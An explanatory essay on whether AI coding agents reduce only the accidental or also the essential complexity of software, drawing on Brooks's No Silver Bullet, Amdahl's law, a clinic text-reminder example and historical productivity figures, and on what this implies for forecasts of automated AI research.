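# Does AI coding remove the essential complexity of software, and what does that imply for automated AI research?

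## What essential and accidental complexity are

Software engineers distinguish two kinds of difficulty in building a program. Essential complexity is part of the problem itself, so it remains whatever tools the builders use. Accidental complexity comes from the tools and machines of the day, and better ones could remove it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks drew the distinction in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), where he argued that the big advances in programming up to then had removed only accidental difficulties, and that this limits how much any further tool can improve productivity.

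AI systems that write code are the latest such tool. Whether they too remove only accidental complexity matters for AI research, because AI researchers do much of their work through software. Many experts expect AI progress to speed up massively once AI can do AI research without people, according to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch also warns that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and code is very easy to measure. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise says that the company can easily count the code its researchers produce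 but is uncertain how that count relates to research progress. If AI has sped up only the writing of code, research may speed up by far less than code output has grown, since somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

### Brooks's definitions

Brooks took the terms "essence" and "accident" from Aristotle. He defines the essence of a program as a set of interlocking concepts: the data, the relationships among them, the algorithms and the function calls. These concepts are very precise and detailed, and they stay the same if a programmer rewrites the program in another language. The accidents are the work of putting the concepts into a programming language and fitting the result to a machine with limited memory and speed.

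The word "accidental" confused some readers, so Brooks explained in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), a chapter he added to the anniversary edition of his book *The Mythical Man-Month*, that he meant something close to "incidental", not a matter of chance or misfortune. The same chapter applies the distinction to bugs. Overlooking an exceptional case is a conceptual mistake, while mishandling a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) is a mistake of representation. Time spent on debugging is therefore partly essential and partly accidental.

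Brooks wrote that the hard part of building software is "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct".

### A clinic that wants to text its patients

A medical clinic asks for a program that texts patients before their appointments. A programmer who starts from that sentence soon has to stop and ask things:

- How long before? A day's notice gives the clinic time to refill a slot, while two hours' notice catches people who forget. For a patient who books at nine for eleven the same morning, the day before has already gone.
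- What should happen when a patient cancels or moves the appointment? If the clinic cancels because a doctor is ill, does the same program tell the patients?
- Can patients opt out, and of what? Someone tired of reminders may still want to hear that the doctor is ill.
- What about shared phones? A mother of three may get three texts for one visit. A text that names the department may tell a husband or a parent something the patient had not told them.

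The answers make up the specification, the statement of what the program must do. Specification also means the work of arriving at that statement, which Brooks considered the hardest single part of building a system. He wrote that clients usually do not know which questions they must answer. The clinic's manager might say that the program should do what the receptionist used to do by telephone, but Brooks considered even that sort of answer too simple. The receptionist knew not to leave a message about a test with whoever picked up, and probably nobody wrote that down. Brooks also held that clients cannot specify a modern program completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. On that view, specification continues during building, and a tool that produces trial versions quickly helps with the essential work too. Brooks listed rapid prototyping among the promising ways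 to attack essential complexity.

Suppose the clinic decides to send one text 24 hours before each appointment, without naming the department, and to let people opt out. The programmer still has to choose a design. The program could queue a text whenever somebody books, but then it has to delete that text whenever the appointment is cancelled, including when a nurse cancels it from another screen. Or the program could check the calendar every ten minutes for appointments that are due a reminder. It would then skip cancelled appointments automatically, but it would need a record of the texts already sent, or some patients would get the same one twice. The programmer also has to decide whether an opt-out belongs to a phone number or a patient. If it belongs to the phone number, a mother who opts out for one of her three children stops the reminders for all of them. If it belongs to the patient,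 she has to opt out three times to stop them all. Choices like these about data, relationships and algorithms make up the conceptual design.

The programmer then has to express the design in code. This includes writing the database query that finds tomorrow's appointments, looking up the field names that the texting company's server requires, and fixing a missing bracket. Brooks thought errors at this level were trivial compared with conceptual ones.

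Testing deals with both accidental and essential complexity. Some tests check the code against the specification, such as whether the text goes out 24 hours ahead. Brooks counted this with the labour of representation. Other tests check the concepts themselves, such as whether 24 hours is early enough for the clinic to refill the slot, or whether anybody thought of the shared phones. Brooks pointed out that even a perfect mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification. The clinic's program could therefore be provably correct and still tell a husband about his wife's appointment.

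Brooks's claim is about where the difficulty comes from, and it does not imply that only people can do essential work. No tool can remove the question of shared phones, because the clinic's patients really do share phones. But an AI system could notice the question and settle it sensibly, which would reduce the human work even though the difficulty remained. A forecast of research speed depends on the amount of human work, so the useful question is whether AI now does specification, design and testing, and how well it does each.

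### Four properties of software

Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

Brooks meant by complexity that software has very many distinct parts for its size, because programmers merge parts that are alike, and that these parts interact, so difficulty grows much faster than length. In the clinic's program, an appointment may be booked, moved or cancelled, the patient may have opted in or out, the phone may be private or shared, and the text message may be unsent, sent or failed. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, and a choice of two languages doubles it to 72. Large systems have far more. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag. Claude, given little more than some text and access to the cluster, found the flag and confirmed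 a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. The fault was hard to find because many parts interacted, which is the difficulty Brooks described, and here an AI system coped with it faster than a person would have. It is debatable whether this was essential complexity, since a debugging flag belongs to the tools rather than the problem.

Conformity is the need to fit systems and institutions that other people designed, often for no deep reason. The clinic's booking software may store telephone numbers with spaces and no country code, while the texting company accepts only the international format. Redesigning the reminder program alone cannot remove the mismatch, but somebody else might be able to. Brooks's 1995 chapter quotes Lars Sodahl, a management consultant in whose experience most complexity in systems work is a symptom of organisations that function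 badly. If two departments of the clinic keep separate calendars, the programmer has to reconcile them unless the clinic merges them.

Changeability comes from success, because people who find a program useful try it on cases its builders never planned for. Programs also outlive the machines they first ran on. A clinic that likes its text reminders will soon want to send flu-vaccination invitations the same way. Those invitations have no appointment attached, so a design that ties every text to an appointment no longer works.

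The last property is invisibility, which means that software has no natural shape in space. A room without a door is obvious on an architect's floor plan. A programmer can draw the clinic's program as a sequence of steps, a flow of data or a web of dependencies, but each drawing leaves out what the others show. The missing link between a nurse's cancellation screen and the queue of texts is easy to overlook in any of them.

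### Where people draw the line differently

Later writers do not all classify design as Brooks did. *The Mythical Agent Month* (2026), an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, counts as accidental everything that tools and processes impose, including the layer of design and documentation that makes a system understandable to engineers. It calls coding agents probably the most powerful tool ever created against accidental complexity. *The Specification Paradox* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the way requirements are defined, agrees that AI reduces accidental complexity, but it groups architectural decisions with the activities that still depend largely on human expertise. Brooks himself placed data structures and algorithms in the essence in 1986, but in 1995 he wrote that much of a program's complexity comes from the implementation and gave data structures and algorithms as examples.

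If a coding agent decides where the clinic's opt-out belongs, it has arguably removed some accidental complexity by O'Reilly's definition, but it has done part of the essential work by Brooks's 1986 definition. Two people could therefore agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether AI handles essential complexity, which is another reason to consider specification, design and testing separately.

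In 1976 Thomas McCabe used the term "essential complexity" for an unrelated measure, a number computed from a program's control flow (the order in which its statements can run). To compute it, one draws the control flow as a graph, repeatedly replaces each loop or if-then-else that has one way in and one way out with a single statement, and counts the independent paths that remain. A well-structured program scores 1, while jumps into or out of the middle of loops raise the number. The number measures how tangled the code is, not whether it does the right thing, so the clinic's program could score 1 and still text the wrong person. Since a rewrite can lower the number, most of what it captures would be accidental for Brooks.

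### Three generations of AI coding tools

The share of the clinic's problem that a developer hands over depends on the tool. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts the tools that have appeared since 2022 into three generations.

Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. The developer has already decided what the program should do and roughly how, and the tool saves time on typing and looking things up.

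From early 2025, developers could use what Demirer and colleagues call "sync" agents, such as Cursor and Claude Code. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and fixes its mistakes while the developer watches and approves. At the clinic, the developer might ask for a text 24 hours before each appointment and let the agent propose the queue or the ten-minute check.

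Agents that work alone ("async" agents) followed within months. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it a task, much as they would a colleague. The agent then works on a machine in the cloud and submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes for somebody to review. Demirer and colleagues note that the boundary between the second and third generations is blurring because products such as Codex and Claude Code can work either way. The size of the task and the amount of supervision are now better ways to distinguish the generations than the name of the product.

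The more of a task a developer hands over at once, the more open questions the AI tool has to deal with. Autocomplete doesn't have to deal with the question of shared phones, but an agent that receives only the clinic's one-sentence request has to ask about them, guess, or miss them. A reviewer who checks only whether the code runs may not notice which of these happened.

### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

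Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In Brooks's terms, the automated researcher would have to come up with the kind of specification that the intern is given.

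The forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for full automation on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The test is met if the leading AI company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent if it fired its whole technical staff. Cotra admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but the test measures progress in AI, whereas counting code would measure only one of the inputs.

Recursive self-improvement goes a step further. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Forecasters care about the loop, in which each successor builds the next one, possibly faster. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thinks AI can already automate much and perhaps all of AI engineering, but leaves open how much of the research it can do. (Jack Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's piece.)

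The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes a similar division. It has one milestone for an Automated Coder, which could replace a project's entire coding staff, and a later one for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The latter would also match the best human's research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The time between the two milestones depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and partly on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work.

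## Brooks's argument against a tenfold gain, and the replies to it

In *No Silver Bullet*, a University of North Carolina technical report from September 1986, Brooks argued that no single development in technology or management promised by itself a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, since a tool that tripled productivity would not have contradicted it. He chose that threshold because people wanted software costs to fall as fast as hardware costs, and hardware had become about a million times better value in 30 years. He expected the many innovations then under way to produce a tenfold gain combined, if people worked at them with discipline. Nine years later, in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, he judged that this forecast had been, if anything, too optimistic.

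The argument has six steps:

1. The time it takes to build a program is the time spent on essential tasks plus the time spent on accidental tasks.
2. A tool that helps people express a program shortens only the accidental tasks.
3. Accidental tasks take less than nine-tenths of the time.
4. Therefore no such tool can make the whole job ten times faster, even if it cuts the accidental tasks to nothing.
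5. Nearly all the developments that people were promoting in 1986 were tools of this kind, and the methods that did reach the essential tasks promised steady progress rather than a leap.
6. Therefore no single development then in view promised a tenfold gain within a decade.

Step 4 follows arithmetically from the first three. Most of the dispute since 1986 has been about step 3, which is an estimate. Step 2 got less attention until AI began to write code.

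### The productivity equation and Amdahl's law

Brooks based the arithmetic on what he called the productivity equation:

Time of task = Σ (frequency)ᵢ × (time)ᵢ

The total time for a job is the number of steps of each kind multiplied by how long each step takes, added up over all the kinds. Suppose the programmer of the clinic's reminder system looks up 20 field names at three minutes each, writes six database queries at ten minutes each, and has four one-hour meetings with the clinic about the rules, for a total of six hours. A tool that makes the look-ups and queries instant saves two hours, so the job is 1.5 times as fast. Improving that tool further can't save more time, because the remaining four hours are all meetings.

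Amdahl's law is the same calculation with only two kinds of work. Let e be the share of the original time that goes on essential tasks, and let k be the factor by which a tool speeds up the rest. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes e + (1 − e)/k, so

speedup = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

If half of a 100-hour job is essential and the tool makes the other half ten times faster, the job takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, a speedup of about 1.8. If only a tenth is essential, it takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a speedup of about 5.3.

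| Essential share (e) | Rest of the job ten times faster (k = 10) | Rest of the job takes no time (k unlimited) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

As k grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/e. A tenfold gain therefore requires the essential share to be at most one-tenth and the accidental share to be at least nine-tenths, as step 3 says. An accidental share of exactly nine-tenths is enough only if the tool eliminates accidental work entirely. If the tool makes accidental work 20 times faster, a tenfold gain requires an essential share of about 5 percent or less. If it makes accidental work ten times faster, a tenfold gain requires that there be no essential work.

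Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which puts e above 0.5 and the limit below 2. That limit is far below the tenfold gain that his published claim ruled out for any single innovation. Most of the tenfold gain he expected from many innovations together therefore had to come from methods that reduce the essential work.

The formula leaves out any work that the tool creates. *The Specification Paradox* points out that people have to understand, check, integrate and maintain AI-generated code, which may offset part of the gain. If the 55-hour job above needs ten more hours of checking, the speedup drops from 1.8 to about 1.5.

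### What Brooks expected of AI

Brooks considered AI as a possible source of a tenfold gain and rejected it. He used two definitions of AI from the software engineer David Parnas. The first is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. The second is a specific set of techniques in which programmers study human experts and write their rules of thumb into a program.

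Brooks gave two reasons for expecting little from AI in the first sense. One was that its methods did not carry over between problems, since speech recognition seemed to have little in common with image recognition. The programmer Dan Luu replied in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020) that neural networks now do both, which removes an important part of the case against AI. Luu added that a greatly improved GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could plausibly make programmers significantly more productive. Brooks's other reason applies to any technique. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," he wrote. A perfect speech recogniser would let the clinic's programmer dictate code, but the programmer would still have to decide what the code should do.

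AI in the second sense meant expert systems, which combine a base of rules with an engine that draws conclusions from them. Brooks imagined one that suggests likely causes of a bug, crudely at first and more precisely as its rules come to reflect the structure of the program. He thought such systems could be most useful for giving inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones, which he called "no small contribution". The obstacle was that somebody had to find experts who knew why they did things, and then turn their explanations into rules. Language models largely avoid this step because they learn from code and text that programmers have already written. Graham Lee, a software engineer, argues in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (2025) that they do make the contribution Brooks hoped for.

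The AI coding that companies now sell is closer to what Brooks called "automatic programming", which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. People had been anticipating it for almost 40 years when he wrote. Brooks quoted Parnas's remark that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available". Parnas meant that users of these systems usually had to specify the method of solution, not just the problem, and so were still programming. Brooks allowed some exceptions, such as generators of sorting programs and some systems for solving differential equations. In those fields, a few parameters describe the problem, and there are many known methods of solution and explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software.

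Lee comments that now we can. The clinic's one-sentence request has none of the three convenient properties, yet a coding agent will still produce a working program from it, though it may not be the one the clinic needs. Lee adds that Parnas's remark still fits spec-driven development, in which people write a detailed specification for the AI to implement. Someone who spells out the queue, the record of sent texts and the opt-out rule has done the design, and the agent then acts much like a compiler for English.

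Program verification, or proving a program correct, was another candidate. Brooks expected it to matter for software such as secure operating systems but not to save labour. Proofs took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs, and proofs can contain mistakes too. Easier proofs would weaken the objection about effort, but not his objection that much of the essential work is finding the mistakes in the specification.

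### Four methods that reduce essential work

Brooks thought the essential tasks could be made easier. He recommended buying software instead of building it, prototyping quickly, growing programs in small steps, and training great designers. AI coding reduces the work involved in some of these much more than in others.

Buying software saves essential work as well as accidental work, because the vendor has already decided what the program does. In 1986 a $100,000 product cost about as much as employing one programmer for a year, and its customers shared the cost of designing it. Brooks thought customers had come to accept packaged software mainly because hardware had become cheap. In 1960 someone buying a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Later buyers of $50,000 office machines couldn't afford that, so they changed their payroll procedures to fit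 the package.

AI coding has the opposite effect, since it makes custom programs cheaper. Jorge Arango, who writes about design, expects the resulting systems to suit their users better than packages do. But this takes design, which he considers still mainly a human job (*after forty years still no silver bullet*, 2026). A clinic that replaces its packaged reminder program with a custom one must decide for itself how to handle shared phones and opt-outs, which the vendor had already worked out. Its costs may fall while the total amount of essential work increases.

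AI helps most clearly with rapid prototyping, where Arango thinks language models come closest to a silver bullet. Lee describes a programmer who types a request, gets a program that does entirely the wrong thing, and realises what the request left out. Lee considers this progress, and probably faster than building a prototype by hand and returning to the customer two weeks later. But Brooks described a prototype as a program that does the main job and typically ignores the exceptions, so the clinic's manager could try one for an hour and never think of shared phones.

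Prototypes also help the programmer work out the design. Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation*, treat the first specification as a hypothesis at best, since many design decisions take shape only as somebody writes the code. Unmesh Joshi, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, uses language models to see several alternatives quickly, sometimes by having them rewrite the same code in another programming language. But he advises against letting a model write the core of a program whose concepts are still unsettled, because people who only review code miss the thinking that goes into writing it. If Joshi is right, part of the time AI saves on expression was design time, and programmers will have to spend some of it elsewhere.

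Growing a program means starting with something that runs but does almost nothing, then adding one function after another. Brooks reported that his student teams could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build from a finished plan. With agents, each addition takes little effort, but it is less clear whether the program stays easy to extend. Wes McKinney, a programmer whose article on agents O'Reilly republished, found that agents began to struggle with their own earlier code as some projects approached 100,000 lines. They had added so much unnecessary code that they had to work around it with every new change. He also warned that these problems might look quaint within two years.

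Brooks considered great designers the most important of the four, and put the difference between a great designer and an average one at close to tenfold. If that figure is right, an AI system that let average designers produce great designs would come close to being a silver bullet by itself. Brooks thought good methods could turn poor designs into good ones but not into great ones, which came from great designers. Language models have spread good practice, but McKinney, who no longer writes code by hand, still finds that agents struggle with design problems that have no precedent. A smaller gain is already possible, because one good designer with several agents can build what used to take a team and has to explain the design to fewer people.

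### Luu's objection: nobody can bound the accidental share

Luu rejects step 3, the estimate that accidental tasks take less than nine-tenths of the time. This share depends on which tasks programmers do, and that depends on their tools. People do not attempt problems that present tools make far too laborious, so the estimate leaves out the enormous accidental difficulty in those problems. A correct limit on future gains would have to include all the problems that people will take on once better tools exist, and would also have to anticipate every kind of tool. Luu thinks both are impossible. Brooks judged each kind of tool he knew to be ineffective or nearly exhausted, but Luu argues that several of them, including programming languages, went on to produce large gains.

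Luu gives two examples from work at a software company. In the first, the task was to copy about a terabyte of logs from other machines and classify their contents. Luu wrote the parsing script in a few minutes, using a modern language and a ready-made library for matching patterns in text. In 1986 there was no comparable language and no easy way to find and download such a library, so Luu would have been lucky to finish the parsing in an hour. Copying the logs in parallel, with tolerable error handling, would also have taken more than ten times as long.

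Luu judged that the work in the 2020 version of the task was still almost entirely accidental, and found the essential part too small to estimate. The job would have been trivial if the company had already exported the data to its metrics system. With a more uniform log format, an ordinary search tool would have done it without new code.

In the second example, Luu queried and plotted data on how efficiently the company's software used its machines. The store held about 100 petabytes, and one query could use about a year of processor time and still finish within minutes. Luu calculates that each query would have required about ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and only 27 of those were ever built, by one count. Writing the query would have taken more than ten times as long, and drawing the plots at least a hundred times as long. More importantly, nobody at a consumer software company in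 1986 would have thought of the task. Even with 2020 tools, Luu had to keep in mind more than a hundred details of the query system and as many of the plotting library, and doubts that more than 1 percent of the complexity was essential. If the working time divided in the same way, Amdahl's law would allow a further hundredfold speedup.

Luu's numbers depend on what counts as accidental. Brooks would treat inconsistent log formats as a problem of conformity, like the clinic's mismatched telephone numbers, and therefore as essential. Luu treats them as accidental because the company could have arranged its logging differently. Both views are reasonable, and they give very different values of e for the same afternoon's work. Luu regards this as a fault in the distinction between essential and accidental complexity, and cites the programmer Michael Feathers's remark that one person's essential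 complexity is another person's accidental complexity.

The examples also mix two kinds of gain. One is doing the same task in less time, which Amdahl's law describes. The other is doing a task that used to be impossible, which is an infinite speedup on that task but brings only the benefit of what the task is worth. People presumably spend their limited time on their most valuable tasks first, so the tasks that a new tool makes feasible may be worth less on average. This would apply to AI research too, where AI coding lets researchers run analyses that they would once have skipped.

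Even so, I think the core of Luu's objection holds.

Amdahl's law limits how much a tool can speed up a fixed list of tasks, based on how long each task takes with today's tools. Over several decades the list changes, so the law does not limit what programmers will achieve in that time.

### Brooks's 1995 estimate and Bennett's reply

Brooks revisited the accidental share of the work in 1995 and called it a question of fact that measurement could in principle settle. He estimated it at about half or less, which he labelled as opinion, and said nobody had told him, publicly or privately, that it was as high as nine-tenths. Luu has since put it far above nine-tenths for everyday work in 2020, and above nine-tenths for the low-level programming that some people did in 1986.

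Brooks had also answered an earlier version of Luu's objection. The computer scientist David Harel imagined *No Silver Bullet* appearing in 1952 with the same claims, which later progress would have refuted. Brooks replied that nobody could have made those claims in 1952, when accidental difficulties were obviously most of the problem, and that his argument applied only once tools had removed most of them. Luu doubts that people can tell, in their own time, whether most of the difficulty is accidental. An assembly programmer in 1955 might well have thought assembly was as good as a language could be, and Luu has met programmers in this century who still think so.

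Brooks wrote in the same chapter that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". Luu observes that if accidental work was at most nine-tenths of the total in 1986, a tenfold gain from removing it would leave none for better tools to remove by 2026, a conclusion Luu finds absurd.

James Bennett, a programmer who builds web applications, comes close to defending it in *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026). Bennett suspects the accidental share is now far below nine-tenths, and would be surprised if removing all of it even doubled productivity in many mature fields. Twenty years ago, web frameworks could already generate the skeleton of a database application from a short description. Bennett's time goes into talking to people who want software, finding out what they need, writing specifications, dividing up the work, testing prototypes and reviewing code.

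Bennett quotes a comparison by the head of the networking company Tailscale. Claude writes code in three minutes that would have taken a programmer 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The total falls from 330 minutes to 303, a speedup of 1.09. These figures measure elapsed time, and the programmer can do other work during the review, so the gain in output per hour worked could be larger.

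Bennett also cites Brooks's rule of thumb from *The Mythical Man-Month* that coding takes one-sixth of the time on a software task. A tool that speeds up only coding can therefore make the whole task at most 1.2 times as fast. But Brooks's rule gave half of the total time to testing, and current agents write tests, run them and fix the faults they find. The 1.2 limit therefore applies better to autocomplete than to agents.

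Bennett and Luu may both be describing their own work correctly. If e is 0.5 for Bennett's projects and 0.01 for Luu's queries, a programmer who divides the day equally between the two kinds of work has an average e of about 0.26, and a perfect tool for accidental tasks would make them about four times as productive. Neither Bennett nor Luu timed the essential and accidental parts separately, so these shares are impressions, though they can be partly checked against the measured gains from earlier tools.

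### When the tool also specifies and designs

Both sides of that dispute accept step 2, that a tool for expressing programs shortens only the accidental tasks. But a coding agent that turns one sentence from the clinic into a reminder program also makes design decisions. It chooses between the queue and the ten-minute check, and it settles, deliberately or by default, who can opt out of what. Brooks's limit does not apply to that part of its work, because the agent can also reduce the time people spend on specification and design.

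Bennett accepts that a true silver bullet would have to reduce the essential difficulty, and argues that today's language models do not, because using them well consists largely of specifying and designing the software they write. This claim is only about present models, and later ones could make it false even if Brooks's arithmetic is right. In the O'Reilly article, McKinney makes the stronger claim that figuring out what to build was always the hard part and that even a flawless coding agent would not change that. This is true if "coding" means only implementation, but an agent that was also good at finding out what the clinic needs would change it.

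Some recent writers treat the point as settled. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) lists understanding users' needs, negotiating trade-offs, designing abstractions and managing change as essential work that generative AI does not remove. That work still has to be done, just as the question of shared phones still has to be answered, but AI might do some of it.

*Agentic Software* (2026) offers a possible reason why people find this work hard. Ten components form 45 pairs, and if each pair either interacts or doesn't, there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of interaction, about 35 trillion. Real systems use only a tiny part of that space, but the number of patterns grows extremely fast with each new component, while people's capacity to reason about them stays about the same. If that capacity is the constraint, an AI system that can process more of a program at once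 might handle the same essential complexity more easily.

Amdahl's law needs only one more term to cover this case. If AI makes the essential work m times faster in human time, then

speedup = 1 / (e/m + (1 − e)/k)

If half the work is essential and the other half becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1.8. Eliminating the accidental half would raise it only to 2, while doubling the speed of the essential half instead would raise it to 3.3. Even if coding took no time, a tenfold gain would require the essential half to go at least five times faster.

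How large m can get depends partly on how well AI specifies and designs software, which researchers have begun to test, and also on what people still have to do themselves. The agent has to ask about unwritten rules like the receptionist's, the clinic has to decide whether a refilled slot matters more than a reminder close to the appointment, and somebody may have to check the agent's decisions. If asking, deciding and checking together take a quarter as long as specification and design used to, a job that was half essential can go at most eight times faster. If they take just as long, the limit is 2 again.

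## What earlier languages and tools did for productivity

The productivity gains from earlier tools are an indirect check on Brooks's and Luu's estimates of how much of programming was accidental, though the evidence is thin. Researchers and firms measured Fortran and time-sharing when they were new, but many later figures are estimates by experienced programmers, and few studies compare old and new tools on the same task.

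### From machine code to Fortran

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote programs in the instructions of a particular machine, either as numbers or as short symbolic names (assembly language), and kept track of memory addresses themselves. Fortran, which IBM developed for its 704 computer from 1954 to 1957, let them write formulas in a notation close to that of mathematics. A program called a compiler translated the formulas into machine instructions.

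IBM's preliminary specification for Fortran (1954) broke down each dollar that customers spent on solving an average problem. Less than 25 cents went to analysis and planning, more than 25 cents to staff for coding and debugging, about 25 cents to machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents to machine time for running the finished program. IBM promised that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and would therefore cut the total cost by more than half.

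The same figures show a limit on how much human work Fortran could save. If planning took 20 cents and coding and debugging took 30, eliminating coding and debugging would have made the staff 2.5 times as productive. A tenfold gain would have required planning to take only about 5 of those 50 cents.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one job done with the finished system. After a one-day course, a programmer wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, so the programmer studied it to find the faulty statement, rewrote that statement, and got a correct program. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. With eight-hour days, that makes Fortran about six times as fast, leaving out the course.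 But nobody coded the job both ways, and Backus and colleagues warn that one case seldom means much, especially when the system's own developers choose it.

Better figures came a year later. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that most sites with a 704 could not say accurately what programming cost them. The Service Bureau Corporation could, because it wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of working time and machine time. Its average cost per debugged instruction with Fortran was about a quarter of that with assembly language. Machine instructions are a reasonable unit, since a given job needed about the same number either way. However, the firm was comparing different jobs, and the easier ones may have been written in Fortran.

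According to Backus, programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. Fortran made that part about four times cheaper, which by Amdahl's law made the total 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper. It also often cut elapsed programming time by a factor of ten.

Users evidently thought Fortran was worthwhile. In April 1957, IBM gave the translator to every site with an IBM 704 computer, and a year later, more than half of 26 surveyed sites were using Fortran for most of their problems.

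### Brooks's factor of five

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages, such as Fortran, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He gave no source, but he had worked out a similar figure in his 1975 book, *The Mythical Man-Month*.

Programmers on IBM's OS/360 operating system, working in assembly language, produced 600 to 800 debugged instructions per person-year on control programs and 2,000 to 3,000 on language translators. Fernando Corbató of MIT reported 1,200 lines per person-year for Multics, which included both kinds of program and used the high-level language PL/I. This rate was similar to those for OS/360, although each PL/I line did the work of about three to five assembly instructions. Brooks concluded that programmers write roughly the same number of statements per year in any language, so a language whose statements each do more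 work can raise productivity by "as much as five times".

That compares different teams building different systems. Brooks's rule of thumb was that compilers were three times as hard as ordinary applications, and operating systems three times as hard as compilers. Differences that large between kinds of program could easily hide or exaggerate a fivefold difference between languages. A System Development Corporation cost-estimation handbook, cited in the notes to *The Mythical Man-Month*, put the gain at three to one. Five was the top of Brooks's range in 1975, but by 1986 he presented it as the minimum that most observers accepted.

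### Time-sharing

Under batch processing, a programmer handed in a job and often waited hours for the result. Time-sharing let many people use one computer from their own terminals by running each program in turn for a fraction of a second. Brooks thought programmers gained mainly because they no longer forgot the details of their work while they waited. He thought the gain was smaller than that from high-level languages. He also expected no further benefit once the computer responded within about a tenth of a second, since people do not notice shorter delays.

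In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) tested this tool in controlled experiments. They had 12 experienced programmers write two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program at a terminal and the other under simulated batch conditions, with a two-hour wait for every run. According to the paper, debugging was 50 to 300 percent faster at the terminal.

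The recorded hours included waiting time, when a programmer could have done something else. The difference in raw hours was not statistically significant with so few people, though it became significant after adjusting for coding skill. Differences among programmers were much larger. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. This range mixes terminal and batch users, however. Lampson (1967) criticised an earlier report of the experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant.

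*Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975), a report for the US Army, reproduced a summary of ten studies comparing time-sharing with batch processing. The median advantage of time-sharing in working hours was only 1.2 to 1. Three of the nine studies that reported hours favoured batch processing, and the two experiments from Sackman's group found the largest advantages for time-sharing, at 1.6 and 1.9 to 1. All the programs were small, taking a few days of work at most.

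The Army therefore measured its programmers' ordinary work in the first half of 1974. They completed 24 tasks in batch mode and 27 with time-sharing. Batch tasks took 0.94 hours per line of code and time-sharing tasks took 0.46, so output per hour doubled. But only about 16 percent of working time in batch mode went to unproductive activities such as walking to the computer centre. Eliminating those would make the work just 1.2 times as fast, so the rest of the gain must have come from faster work at the desk or terminal, or from differences between the two sets of tasks.

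*The Mythical Man-Month* says that interactive programming at least doubles productivity. The figures behind this, from John Harr of Bell Labs, included only one interactive program. Its programmers wrote 8,000 instructions per person-year, compared with 4,000 for a batch program about a quarter of its size on the same type of computer.

### Environments, scripting languages and libraries

Integrated programming environments such as Unix and Interlisp made it easier to use programs together by providing shared libraries and common file formats. Unix also let users send one program's output straight into another. Programmers could often combine existing tools instead of writing new ones. Brooks wrote that people perceived gains of "integral factors", meaning at least a doubling, but he was reporting their impression, not a measurement. He expected only marginal gains from later environments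 because developers had already dealt with the biggest problems.

Brooks expected diminishing returns from new languages because the first high-level languages had already removed the largest share of accidental work. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu points out that Brooks wrote this just before the rise of scripting languages such as Perl, which appeared in 1987. These languages let programmers write short programs with little boilerplate. Languages that manage memory automatically then came to be used for most programming.

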